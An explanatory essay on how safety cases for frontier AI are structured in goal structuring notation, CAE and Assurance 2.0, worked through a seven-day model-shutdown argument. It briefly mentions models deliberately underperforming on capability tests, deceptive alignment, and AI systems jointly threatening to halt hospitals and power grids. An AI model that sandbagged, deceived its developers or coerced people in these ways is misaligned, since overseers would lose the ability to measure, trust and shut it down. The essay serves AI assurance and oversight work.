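# Structuring safety cases for AI under uncertainty: goal structuring notation and its alternatives

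## What is a safety case, and where does uncertainty enter it?

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator reads it before deciding whether to approve the system. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft for decades. Since 2024, AI developers and government researchers have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

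The top-level claim is the conclusion the writer wants to establish. For example, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim that deploying a certain AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can check such a claim directly, so the writer breaks it into narrower sub-claims that should together establish it, and keeps going until each is narrow enough to check against evidence, such as a test result or a monitoring log. Writers often draw the result as a tree, in goal structuring notation (GSN) or its close relative Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

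*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an argument about outcomes, so following every recognised practice is not enough. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The writer also has to define the scope within which the argument holds. In the paper's sketch of a case for a widely available AI model, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some extra training. Beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new case.

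"Safe enough" needs a definition too. Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard, and they define risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. They do not expect to eliminate risk entirely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a nuclear plant, where some risk of a radiological spill always remains because of what the plant does. Residual risk is what remains after a developer has removed the hazards it can and reduced the others, and a "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept it. The British test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop when the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

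A developer could also set a numerical threshold for unacceptable risk. In an illustrative example from Buhl and colleagues, risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The usual method of multiplying probability by severity works less well for the most extreme harms because, as Feakins and colleagues point out, even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to come with infinite severity.

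### From nuclear plants to AI models

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. In many industries at the time, assurance meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow the rules without thinking through how its own system might fail.

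One of those accidents was the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. According to Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), the first was that operators should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation. Regulations followed in 1992, and under them an operator could not lawfully begin until the regulator had accepted its case. HSE, the British safety regulator, later studied their effects in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Military aviation also adopted safety cases. Evidence cited by Feakins and colleagues indicates that by 2014 three-quarters of British military aircraft had one written in GSN.

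Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer, although practitioners mostly think that they work. Critics worry that safety cases give false assurance, and engineers call a case written to rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Two developers had already included the idea in their safety policies. Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for a future, more dangerous class of model, and Google DeepMind listed a safety case that would need validation by a red team, a group whose job is to attack the system. AISI acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of 2024, so it set out to produce sketches, guessing at details where it had to.

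By the end of 2026, developers had begun to use the term for their own practice, with reservations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases, along with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

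Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. An aircraft is safe to fly because of the engineering decisions its makers took throughout development, not because the test planes didn't crash. Too many AI safety cases, in their view, argue only that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong.

### Offline within seven days

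A small piece of a safety case makes it easier to see where the doubts lie. Barrett and colleagues start from a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm through cyberattacks. One branch deals with kinds of attack that nobody has seen before. Testers cannot measure a model's skill at an attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer argues that it would notice such an attack and switch the model off before the damage grew too large. The part about speed, lightly reworded, goes like this:

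**Claim:** A model that enables a new kind of cyberattack is offline within seven days.

- (a) Incident monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within one day.
- (b) The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection.
- (c) The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.
- Warrant: these steps follow one another without delay.

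The details are hypothetical, and Barrett and colleagues do not present the argument as strong. The top-level claim in (c) is the claim about unacceptable cyber risk, several levels further up. It may become false on the day the attack appears, before anyone notices, but it seems sensible to start the last day when the developer accepts, based on the revised case, that the claim no longer holds.

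One day, five days and one day add up to seven only if no time is lost between the steps. The warrant rules out such delays. Without it, the developer could finish the revision on day six, and a committee could then take three days to agree that the model is no longer safe enough. All three sub-claims could be true and the model would still be running on day eight. Anyone who accepts (a), (b), (c) and the warrant has to accept the claim.

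### Where the doubts come from

A safety case can be logically valid and still be open to doubt. The evidence may be poor, or it may be good but fail to establish the claim that rests on it. The writer may also have left out a danger.

Evidence comes from measurements, which can be wrong or sparse. For (a), the developer might rely on automated searches of dark-web chat groups and on threat reports that companies' security teams share. These sources record only the attacks that monitoring caught. Barrett and colleagues note that attackers work to stay hidden and sometimes exploit a weakness for long periods before anyone finds out. The researchers think it quite likely that doubt about undetected attacks would remain after a review.

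Tests on the models themselves raise similar problems. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues ask whether testers are finding everything a model can do, and whether future models might underperform on purpose. As AISI observes, a red team's failure to break a safeguard is reassuring only if the team was capable and had good reason to try hard, so the developer also needs evidence about the red team.

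Even accurate evidence may not establish a claim. In the example, the developer supports (c) with a successful test of its emergency shutdown procedure. Even if the test went exactly as reported, (c) is a prediction about what executives will do when shutting down the model costs them real money. The developer therefore also needs a side-claim that the test was representative of real conditions. Barrett and colleagues raise a doubt about this side-claim because staff may not follow the procedure under pressure. More tests of the same sort would do little to answer that doubt.

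Another branch of the same case has a wider gap of this kind. The developer observes that no new type of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after detection, and concludes that an AI-enabled attack will not either. Even if the historical record is accurate, it may be a poor basis for predicting the damage from attacks that use a new technology.

An omission is harder to find than a weak step, because a danger that nobody listed has no claim for a reviewer to question. Feakins and colleagues say it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should list, or who should decide. The 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues, which shaped much of the later work, covers only catastrophes on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. But a model that pursues a subtly wrong goal is a hazard well below that scale, and it is not obvious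 at what point a developer should list it. The seven-day example also has an omission. Barrett and colleagues mention that their fragment covers only financial harm, so an attack that shut down a hospital's equipment might barely count.

If nobody can list the new attacks in advance, the developer can still monitor for them, but Barrett and colleagues find that justifying the monitoring leads back to the same problem. Nobody can be sure of spotting an attack without knowing what it looks like, so some doubt about the monitoring remains. To accept that doubt responsibly, someone has to assess the risk, which means estimating the harm from attacks that nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the problem will recur across frontier AI, and suggest putting more weight on resilience, the capacity to withstand unforeseen harms. That looks sensible, though the developer would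 then have to argue that the resilience was sufficient without knowing what those harms would be.

### A probability in the claim, and confidence in the claim

Probabilities can play two roles in a safety case, and the two are easy to confuse. A developer can write a probability into a claim, for instance that the chance of cyber misuse causing more than a certain amount of damage is below Z%. A reader can also assign a probability to that claim being true, which is the reader's confidence in the claim.

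Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, and the past record is a fair guide, one can be 95% confident in this forecast. The 95% describes the forecaster's methods and record. The forecast could also include a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun, and one could still ask how far to trust the forecaster who gave that figure.

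Unlike AI developers, a forecaster who predicts the weather every day soon has a long record to judge by. Developers have written few safety cases for frontier AI, and many of the disasters they want to rule out have never happened, so confidence in a safety case has to come from something other than a track record.

A decision-maker can greatly underestimate risk by looking only at the probability stated in a claim and not at the confidence in that claim. Say a developer argues that the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in ten million, and a reviewer has 95% confidence in that claim. The other 5% is the chance that the claim is false, not the chance of disaster, and if the claim is false the reviewer may know very little about the real risk. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster would then be one in a thousand. The overall chance would be about one in 20,000, or 500 times the figure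 in the claim. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the developer is mistaken, so lowering the figure in the claim would hardly change the total.

A developer can to some extent trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. It can claim that the system poses no cyber risk, which few reviewers will believe with much confidence, or it can make a weaker, probabilistic claim that is easier to defend. How safe one should think the system is depends on both the strength of the claim and the confidence in it, and Barrett and colleagues do not commit to a formula for combining them. The seven-day argument makes a strong claim. It contains no probabilities, and (a) covers every new kind of attack, so a single attack that goes unnoticed until day two makes (a) false. "Monitoring detects most new kinds of attack within a day" would be far easier to believe, but together with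 (b), (c) and the warrant it would no longer establish that the model is always offline within the week.

In older industries, published standards often specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Carmakers have ISO 26262 for their electronics, and aircraft software makers have DO-178C. Barrett and colleagues identified no such standard for frontier AI in 2025, so each developer had to decide for itself how much confidence was enough.

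## How does goal structuring notation set out an argument?

Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a set of symbols for drawing an argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s, borrowing heavily from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation, publishes the current rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Engineers mostly use GSN to argue about safety, but it works for any subject. SCSC points out that drawing an argument does not make it true. A diagram shows what its author claims and on what grounds, and the reader still has to decide whether to believe it.

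### Symbols and arrows

GSN has six elements, each with its own shape.

| Element | Shape | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short description of how the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to a piece of evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Background that the reader needs, such as a definition |
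| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for including a goal or strategy, or for wording it a certain way |

Goal structuring notation calls an item of evidence a "solution". A solution points to something, such as a test report, but makes no claim. A statement of what the report shows belongs in a goal directly above the solution.

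Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. "SupportedBy" arrows have solid heads and run down the page, from a goal to whatever supports it. "InContextOf" arrows have hollow heads and run sideways, from a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. A definition or assumption attached to a goal also applies to everything beneath that goal, but a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

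When several SupportedBy arrows leave one goal, they jointly represent a single claim that the sub-goals, if all true, are enough to establish the goal. The individual arrows do not represent separate shares of the support.

A strategy is a comment on that step. SCSC compares it to the note "divide both sides by y" between two lines of algebra, which helps the reader follow but is not part of the equation. An author should be able to delete every strategy without breaking the argument. A common mistake is to put a claim inside a strategy, where it tends to go unsupported because readers do not look for claims there.

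A hollow diamond at the bottom of a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has not yet argued for it. Another mark, "uninstantiated", flags a placeholder such as "system X" that the author still has to replace with something specific.

People call these diagrams trees, although a GSN element may have more than one parent, so the same test report can support two branches. Loops are not allowed, because a claim in a loop would support itself.

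### Every goal is true or false

SCSC defines a claim as "a true or false statement", and requires each goal to be a sentence with a subject and a verb. The British Ministry of Defence has the same rule in ASEMS Online's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, and gives the example "Component A has no critical failure modes". By this rule, "Incident monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within one day" can be a goal because it is either true or false, but "monitoring for new cyberattacks" cannot, because it is only a topic.

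The rule makes authors more precise. SCSC lists words that mean little without a definition, such as "timely", "effective" and "normal". A developer who writes that it will take a model offline "in a timely manner" therefore has to specify how many days that means. A sentence with two claims should become two goals, since one could be true and the other false. SCSC also tells authors to think twice about "all" and "every", which easily overstate a claim. But a claim can also be too cautious to be useful. For example, "Some hazards have been identified" is easy to defend but gives the reader almost no information.

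A goal may contain a number. One of SCSC's examples gives the rate of a hazardous failure as one in 100,000 per hour. That statement is either true or false, but the rule doesn't require anyone to know which.

### The seven-day argument in GSN

The argument about taking a model offline within seven days could look like this in GSN, with each element indented under the one it belongs to:

- Goal: A model that enables a new kind of cyberattack is offline within seven days.
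  - Context: the developer's definition of "a new kind of cyberattack".
  - Strategy: argument by dividing the seven days into detection, revision and shutdown.
    - Assumption: These steps follow one another without delay.
    - Goal (a): Incident monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within one day.
      - Solution: records of dark-web searches and shared threat reports.
    - Goal (b), undeveloped: The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection.
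    - Goal (c): The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.
      - Context: the top-level claim, which is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
      - Solution: report of the emergency shutdown test.

Goal (b) has the hollow diamond because nothing supports it yet. The developer may well have a written procedure for revising the safety case, but a timed rehearsal would be better evidence, because a procedure doesn't show that staff can make the revision in five days.

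GSN has no element specifically for warrants, so the warrant appears here as an assumption attached to the strategy. This is the nearest fit because the assumption states what must hold for the sub-goals to support the goal.

### Recording a challenge

The 2021 edition of the standard added symbols for disagreement, which SCSC calls the dialectic extension. A critic, who may be the argument's own author, writes a counter-claim as a goal or cites counter-evidence as a solution. A dashed "Challenges" arrow runs from it to its target, which can be any element or arrow in the argument. If the challenge succeeds, the critic draws a cross over the target to mark it as defeated. SCSC sometimes calls the challenge a "defeater", whether or not it succeeds.

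Suppose a security company reports a new kind of attack that ran for three months before anyone noticed. This one case is enough counter-evidence to defeat (a).

The doubt about (c) is that staff may ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure. That would not be a flaw in the test, so the dashed arrow should point at the link between the test report and (c). SCSC warns that critics often challenge sound evidence when they should challenge how the author uses it.

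The arrows from a goal to several sub-goals together represent one assertion, so a critic can't challenge just one arrow. The critic has to challenge the strategy instead, and add one first if the author left it out. In the seven-day tree, someone who expects a committee to delay the revised safety case by three days can directly challenge the assumption about delays.

A challenge can also be challenged. The developer might run unannounced shutdown drills and cite the results against the doubt about staff under pressure. If the results are convincing, the cross moves to the challenge, and the link between the test and (c) stands again. SCSC notes that any challenge left standing in a finished diagram may represent an accepted residual doubt. Experts judge how far a defeat spreads up the tree, and SCSC suggests recording the reasons in the text that accompanies the diagram.

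SCSC uses the terms "rebuttal" and "undercutting" inconsistently. In its advice to reviewers, a rebuttal is evidence that a conclusion is false, and undercutting is an attack on the reasoning. In its example of undercutting, someone concludes that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 mph. If the car is on a private road, the premise is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. In the chapter on the dialectic extension, however, a rebuttal is a challenge supported by an argument, and undercutting means citing contrary facts. SCSC acknowledges the inconsistency and plans to fix it in the next version.

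### The same argument in CAE

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has fewer symbols than GSN. Its claims and evidence correspond to GSN's goals and solutions, and its arguments are separate elements that link each claim to whatever supports it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose CAE over GSN in *Safety case template for frontier AI* because CAE diagrams are easier for newcomers to read.

Each argument is usually one of a few standard types, known as blocks. One block, decomposition, splits a claim into parts. For instance, a developer might argue that a model poses no cyber risk by listing the critical ways it could do harm and addressing each one. This works only if the list is complete, so the developer attaches a side-claim to the argument saying that it is.

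Substitution swaps a claim about one thing for a claim about something similar. In an example from Goemans and colleagues, a model fails a set of test tasks on finding software vulnerabilities, and the developer concludes that it is bad at finding vulnerabilities in general. The side-claim is that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world.

Evidence incorporation, at the bottom of the diagram, links a claim to the evidence that directly shows it. The claim should state only what that evidence establishes. For example, a score sheet can show that the model failed the tasks, but moving from that result to a claim about what the model can do elsewhere requires a substitution.

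All three blocks appear in a CAE version of the seven-day argument:

- Claim: A model that enables a new kind of cyberattack is offline within seven days.
  - Argument: decomposition into three stages.
    - Side-claim (the warrant): These steps follow one another without delay.
    - Claim (a), with its evidence.
    - Claim (b), with no evidence yet.
    - Claim (c): The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.
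      - Argument: substitution of a test for a real emergency.
        - Side-claim: The test was representative of real conditions.
        - Claim: In the test, the developer took the model offline within one day.
          - Argument: evidence incorporation.
            - Evidence: report of the emergency shutdown test.

In CAE, the warrant has its own place, attached to the argument, and the developer can put evidence under it. In the GSN tree it was an assumption, and assumptions by definition have no support. To prove that no time is lost, a developer using GSN would have to redraw the warrant as a fourth goal beside (a), (b) and (c). The logic would still hold, but the reader could no longer see immediately that this goal is about the inference step and the other three are about stages of the work.

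Goemans and colleagues give evidence for some of their side-claims but not others. Outside experts' work supports the side-claim that the developer chose the right scenarios to test. The side-claim that "conventional" and "novel" attacks together cover all cyberattacks needs no evidence because the two words are opposites.

The CAE version also makes explicit a step that the GSN tree left implicit. The GSN tree had a single arrow from (c) to the test report, whereas the CAE version gives the substitution its own element, alongside the side-claim that staff under pressure might make false. A careful GSN author could get much the same result by adding an intermediate goal about the test, but nothing in the notation prompts this.

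### Three arguments about AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, drew a GSN tree for a whole AI safety case. Its top-level claim is that a developer's AI systems will not cause a catastrophe. Directly below it are more concrete claims, such as that all the systems' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) will remain on the developer's servers. One claim supporting that is that outsiders will not steal the weights without meaningful help from AI. Whether this is true depends only on the thieves' skill and the developer's security, so the developer can test it by hiring auditors to try to break in.

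The rest of the tree concerns what the AI systems might do themselves. A large developer may run millions of copies of a model, so Clymer and colleagues divide them into small subsystems, such as one model and the software that monitors it, and argue that each is safe by itself. This division leaves out anything the subsystems could do only together, so the tree needs another branch about interactions between them. For example, AI systems that run hospitals and power grids could threaten to stop work all at once, whereas a threat from a single system would have little effect. The finished diagram is so large that Clymer and colleagues tell readers to zoom in.

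The template by Goemans and colleagues covers a narrower claim, that a model is too weak at hacking to create unacceptable cyber risk. For conventional attacks, the argument goes from that claim to a test score in stages. The developer first picks scenarios, such as the model helping someone without technical skills to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It then chooses tasks to represent each scenario, often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a hidden string of text in a computer system. Finally, it decides how to run the tests and reports the results.

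Most steps have a side-claim that the step is sound. One is that the testers drew out the model's full ability, which could be false if they gave it poor tools or if the model underperformed on purpose. Developers already treated test scores as evidence of safety before this template existed, but writing out the steps lets a critic say which one is weakest.

Feakins and colleagues object to the template's branch on novel attacks, where the claim that the model poses no risk of such attacks rests on evidence with no argument in between. The evidence is monitoring, a protocol for revising the safety case and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. GSN's rules allow a goal to connect straight to a solution, but SCSC counts jumping from a broad claim to a document as a common error. It gives the example of a requirement for "defence in depth" supported only by "plant design", so a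 reader can't tell how the design meets the requirement.

The objection is a fair criticism of the diagram. An emergency protocol could exist and still take a month to carry out. Goemans and colleagues explain in their text how the three items are meant to work together. They also record two defeaters, that harm could arrive faster than anyone can respond and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. But the diagram alone does not show the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The seven-day argument, which Barrett and colleagues developed from this template, supplies part of that reasoning. Claims (a), (b) and (c) match the three items of evidence, each with a deadline, and the warrant joins them.

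Feakins and colleagues also drew their own GSN argument, with the top-level goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two of the many events that could make this false. The first is the model helping someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want while secretly pursuing different goals. The argument that the developer has these events under control divides into branches for development, deployment and post-deployment.

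In the development branch, the developer can include decisions it made long before testing, such as filtering material about weapons out of the training data. A safety case based on tests of the finished model could easily omit this filtering, although it may be one of the main reasons the model is safe. The evidence in the diagram comes from published research, not from any one developer's records, so the diagram works as a plan for a safety case and does not establish that a particular model is safe.

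### What the diagrams show and what they leave out

The arrows make it easy to trace what depends on what. Suppose the shutdown test had taken two days. The developer would have to weaken (c) from one day to two, follow the arrows up to change the seven days to eight, and then check whether anything higher up relied on the seven-day figure. SCSC recommends this procedure whenever evidence falls short of a claim. In a long written report, the developer could easily miss one of these changes.

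The diagram also makes gaps in the argument easy to see, such as a goal with nothing beneath it or a piece of evidence that supports nothing. Software can find some of these faults automatically. On ASEMS Online, the Ministry of Defence advises project teams to draw the diagram early and use it to plan their work, replacing assumptions with evidence as testing proceeds. Feakins and colleagues could object to the missing argument in the cyber template partly because the diagram made the gap so obvious.

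This helps only with gaps between written claims, and the ministry warns that a badly made diagram may look more rigorous than it is.

The basic notation also can't show how strongly something supports a claim. In a GSN diagram, the arrow to a mathematical proof looks the same as the arrow to a list of staff qualifications. On ASEMS Online, however, the ministry ranks types of argument in a rough order of merit, with proofs and repeatable measurements first, then statistical estimates, then independent reviews, and finally indirect evidence such as staff competence.

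GSN has a symbol for "defeated" but none for "weaker", so a judgement that support is weaker must go in the accompanying text. In one SCSC example, a goal has three sub-goals, which might concern the product, the process used to make it and its record in the field. A challenge defeats one of them. SCSC judges that the goal is still valid but that its support is weaker, as is the support for everything that relies on the goal.

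GSN also has no standard way to record how strongly a reader believes a goal. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could assign a probability to each claim, but that is an optional addition to the notation. The standard does allow an author to attach a separate "confidence argument" to a link or a piece of evidence, and to mark the spot with a small solid square. In SCSC's example, the safety case for an insulin pump relies on the pump's design documents. One confidence argument addresses whether the documents are trustworthy, including whether they are the right version. Another addresses whether they still describe the pump in use, since a patient might have altered it. These arguments also consist of true-or-false goals, and the reader still has to work out how much confidence they justify.

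GSN also cannot show that one claim makes another more or less likely. Two branches can share a goal or a piece of evidence, but the notation has no arrow for influence between them. In the seven-day argument, an attack strange enough to escape detection for a week would probably also take longer to understand, so if (a) fails, (b) is more likely to fail too. The tree places (a) and (b) side by side without showing this dependence.

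## What happens when a true-or-false claim is uncertain?

Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of claim (c), that the developer takes the model offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false. The tree can only show (c) as true or false, so it can't include the 90%. The author can keep the true-or-false format by weakening (c) until it is nearly certain, by writing a probability into it, or by arguing in a separate diagram that the support for (c) is good enough. The author can also treat (c) as true once the evidence passes some threshold, as the Assurance 2.0 method does.

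### Changing the claim

A developer can sometimes weaken a claim and keep the argument valid. If the reviewer is 99% sure that a shutdown takes no more than three days, the developer can write "three days" in (c) and "nine days" in the claim above it. But the weaker claim causes a problem higher up in the safety case, where the developer relies on the observation that no new type of attack has done more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after detection. Under the weaker claim, the model could still be running on the eighth day after detection, which the observation doesn't cover.

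An author can state how often failures may occur by putting a probability inside the claim. For example, (a) could become the claim that monitoring detects at least 95% of new kinds of cyberattack within a day. The parent claim then has to change too. If (b) and (c) also hold in at least 95% of cases, the three claims together guarantee only that the model is offline within seven days in at least 85% of cases, because the failures might all happen in different cases.

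In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend this approach whenever a decision needs an explicit number. But small probabilities are hard to support with tests. If all one knows about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n is only about 50%. Airliners need a catastrophic failure rate no worse than about one in a billion per hour, and showing that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Stating a number also doesn't remove the reviewer's doubt about whether the claim is true.

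### A separate confidence argument

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed in 2011 that people writing a safety case should make two arguments. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, 2020) summarises the proposal as a safety argument, which breaks down the safety goal, and a confidence argument, which justifies trusting the safety argument. In the seven-day example, the main tree would include only the claim that the shutdown test supports (c). A second diagram would contain the argument that staff had no warning of the test and used the real shutdown system, and that the timings in the report are right. A reader who just wants to know why the model is supposed to be safe can skip the second diagram.

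In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby (2015) accepts that this makes arguments easier to read but doubts that it does much else. If a step fails without a particular "confidence claim", that claim is really an assumption and belongs in the main argument. The claim that the shutdown test was representative is such an assumption, because an unrepresentative test doesn't establish (c).

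Other confidence claims are not strictly necessary, and it is unclear how much they add. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives an example from the aircraft software standard DO-178C, which calls for the software's high-level requirements to be verifiable. The requirements could be correct even if they were hard to verify, but verifiable ones give a reviewer more reason to trust the other checks. Rushby knows of no established way to measure that extra trust, and worries that authors will add too many such claims "just in case". This criticism seems right to me when confidence arguments are used to measure confidence, but not when they are used to organize a long document.

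### Treating strong evidence as true

Rushby prefers to put all the uncertainty at the bottom of the tree. Reviewers judge whether the evidence for each leaf claim passes a threshold. If it does, they treat the claim as a true premise and use ordinary logic to assess the claims above it. Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) adds a thorough search for reasons to doubt the case. Barrett and colleagues chose Assurance 2.0 for their cyber misuse case because it was among the most developed approaches to measuring confidence, although they note that no more than two of the 19 practitioners in a study named it.

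The logic has to be deductive, which means that if the sub-claims are true, the parent claim must be true. Many safety arguments are looser than this, with sub-claims that only suggest the parent. Rushby objects that a loose step has something missing. If the author knows what it is, they should add it, and if they don't, they can't estimate how much it matters. The seven-day argument would be a loose step without its warrant.

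Assurance 2.0 allows only five types of deductive step, to make these steps easier to write. Three are the CAE blocks for decomposition, substitution and evidence incorporation. The fourth, concretion, replaces a vague claim with a precise one. For example, it could replace "no unacceptable cyber risk" with a limit on damage. The fifth, calculation, works out a number in the parent claim from numbers in the sub-claims, such as a total of seven days from periods of one, five and one.

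A deductive argument can rest on uncertain premises. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the example of the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. The main argument against this is that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material, which is much stronger than saying that an explosion is improbable. But engineers still need probabilities to show that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the material together in a dangerous arrangement.

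Bloomfield and Rushby call their standard for accepting a case "indefeasibility". The developer must have looked for doubts so thoroughly, and answered them so well, that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. This standard is demanding, and deciding whether a case meets it takes judgement.

The evidence required for a claim can depend on the stakes. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software and 26 for software three levels down. Rushby would rather accept weaker evidence for the same claim than weaken the claim, because a weaker claim may no longer imply the claim above it. Even if both options leave the same amount of doubt, Rushby argues that keeping the claim is more practical, because reviewers have a clear procedure for checking deductive steps but none for checking non-deductive ones.

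### How much the evidence adds

The probability of a claim C given evidence E, written P(C|E), can be a poor test of whether the evidence passes the threshold. It may be high only because P(C), the probability of the claim before anyone sees the evidence, was already high.

Suppose one reviewer is 88% sure of (c) before reading the shutdown report, because the company has a good reputation, and 90% sure afterwards. Another reviewer goes from 50% to 90%. Both end up equally confident, but the report barely changed the confidence of the first reviewer, who is relying on the company's reputation. If that reputation is undeserved, the safety case contains little else to support (c).

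Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, therefore use "confirmation measures", which compare the probability before and after. One, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

log( P(C|E) / P(C) )

Another, from the philosopher Ellery Eells, is simply the difference between them:

P(C|E) − P(C)

Both are zero when the evidence makes no difference and negative when it counts against the claim. With logarithms to base 10, they give:

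| P(C) | P(C\|E) | Keynes | Eells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The third row shows that the measures can rank the same evidence differently. Keynes's measure ranks it far above the first row, because the probability has grown tenfold, while Eells's ranks it well below. The third row also shows that a confirmation measure isn't enough by itself, because the claim is still probably false even though the evidence has made it much more likely.

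Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 0.26 in the first row as "rather lukewarm". That seems harsh, since a claim that starts at 50% can at most double in probability, which gives a Keynes measure of 0.30. A measure that I. J. Good used in wartime codebreaking has no such ceiling. It compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

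Good(C, E) = log( P(E|C) / P(E|not C) )

It gives 0.95 for the first row. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against making any one measure a rigid test and suggest using several to prompt different questions. With Good's measure, for instance, the reviewer asks how likely the developer would be to pass the shutdown test even if it could not shut the model down in a real emergency.

In Rushby's model of software testing, software that passes its tests is 99.5% likely to be correct. But faulty software would also pass about one time in three, and even software that failed would be correct 59% of the time. Most of the 99.5% therefore comes from the starting assumption that the software was probably correct. When Rushby adds a check that the specification is clear enough to test against, the chance that faulty software passes falls from 33% to 13%, while the chance that passing software is correct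 rises only from 99.5% to 99.9%. Rushby says the inputs are invented, but a reviewer who looked only at the chance of correctness would hardly notice that the tests had become much better.

The same reasoning favours varied evidence. After one successful shutdown test, a second success is unsurprising, so it adds little. Minutes of a board meeting where executives agreed to bear the cost of a shutdown would be more useful, because the first test gives no particular reason to expect such an agreement.

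Confirmation measures have a further weakness when reviewers combine them with logic. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with a card drawn from a pack. Learning that the card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, so anyone who accepted that claim would have to conclude that the card is red, yet the evidence has no bearing on its colour. They therefore demand support for every part of a compound claim. Claim (c) has at least two parts: executives give the order, and engineers carry it out. A test that starts after the order is given supports only the second part.

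### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

Someone who has just built an argument tends to notice whatever supports it. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) regard vigorous, sceptical debate as the best defence against this bias. In Assurance 2.0, anyone can attach a vague doubt to any part of the case. The developer must then investigate the doubt and either dismiss it or refine it into a defeater, a specific claim about what is wrong.

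Bloomfield and Rushby sort defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater attacks the claim, an undermining defeater attacks the evidence, and an undercutting defeater attacks the reasoning that connects the two. The philosopher John Pollock introduced rebutting and undercutting defeaters, and Weinstock and colleagues later added the undermining kind.

All three could apply to claim (c). If the developer took four days to withdraw a model in an earlier incident, that rebuts (c), because it is a direct reason to think the claim is false. If whoever timed the shutdown test started the clock only after the whole team had assembled, that undermines the test report. The reported time would be too low, although a real shutdown might still take less than a day. If the timing was accurate but staff knew about the test a week in advance, that undercuts the step from the test to (c), because they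 would not have that warning in a real emergency.

Each defeater needs a different answer. Repeating the test with a properly started clock would deal with the undermining defeater but not the undercutting one, which requires an unannounced drill. Neither test would fully answer the rebuttal unless the developer could also show what had changed since the four-day incident.

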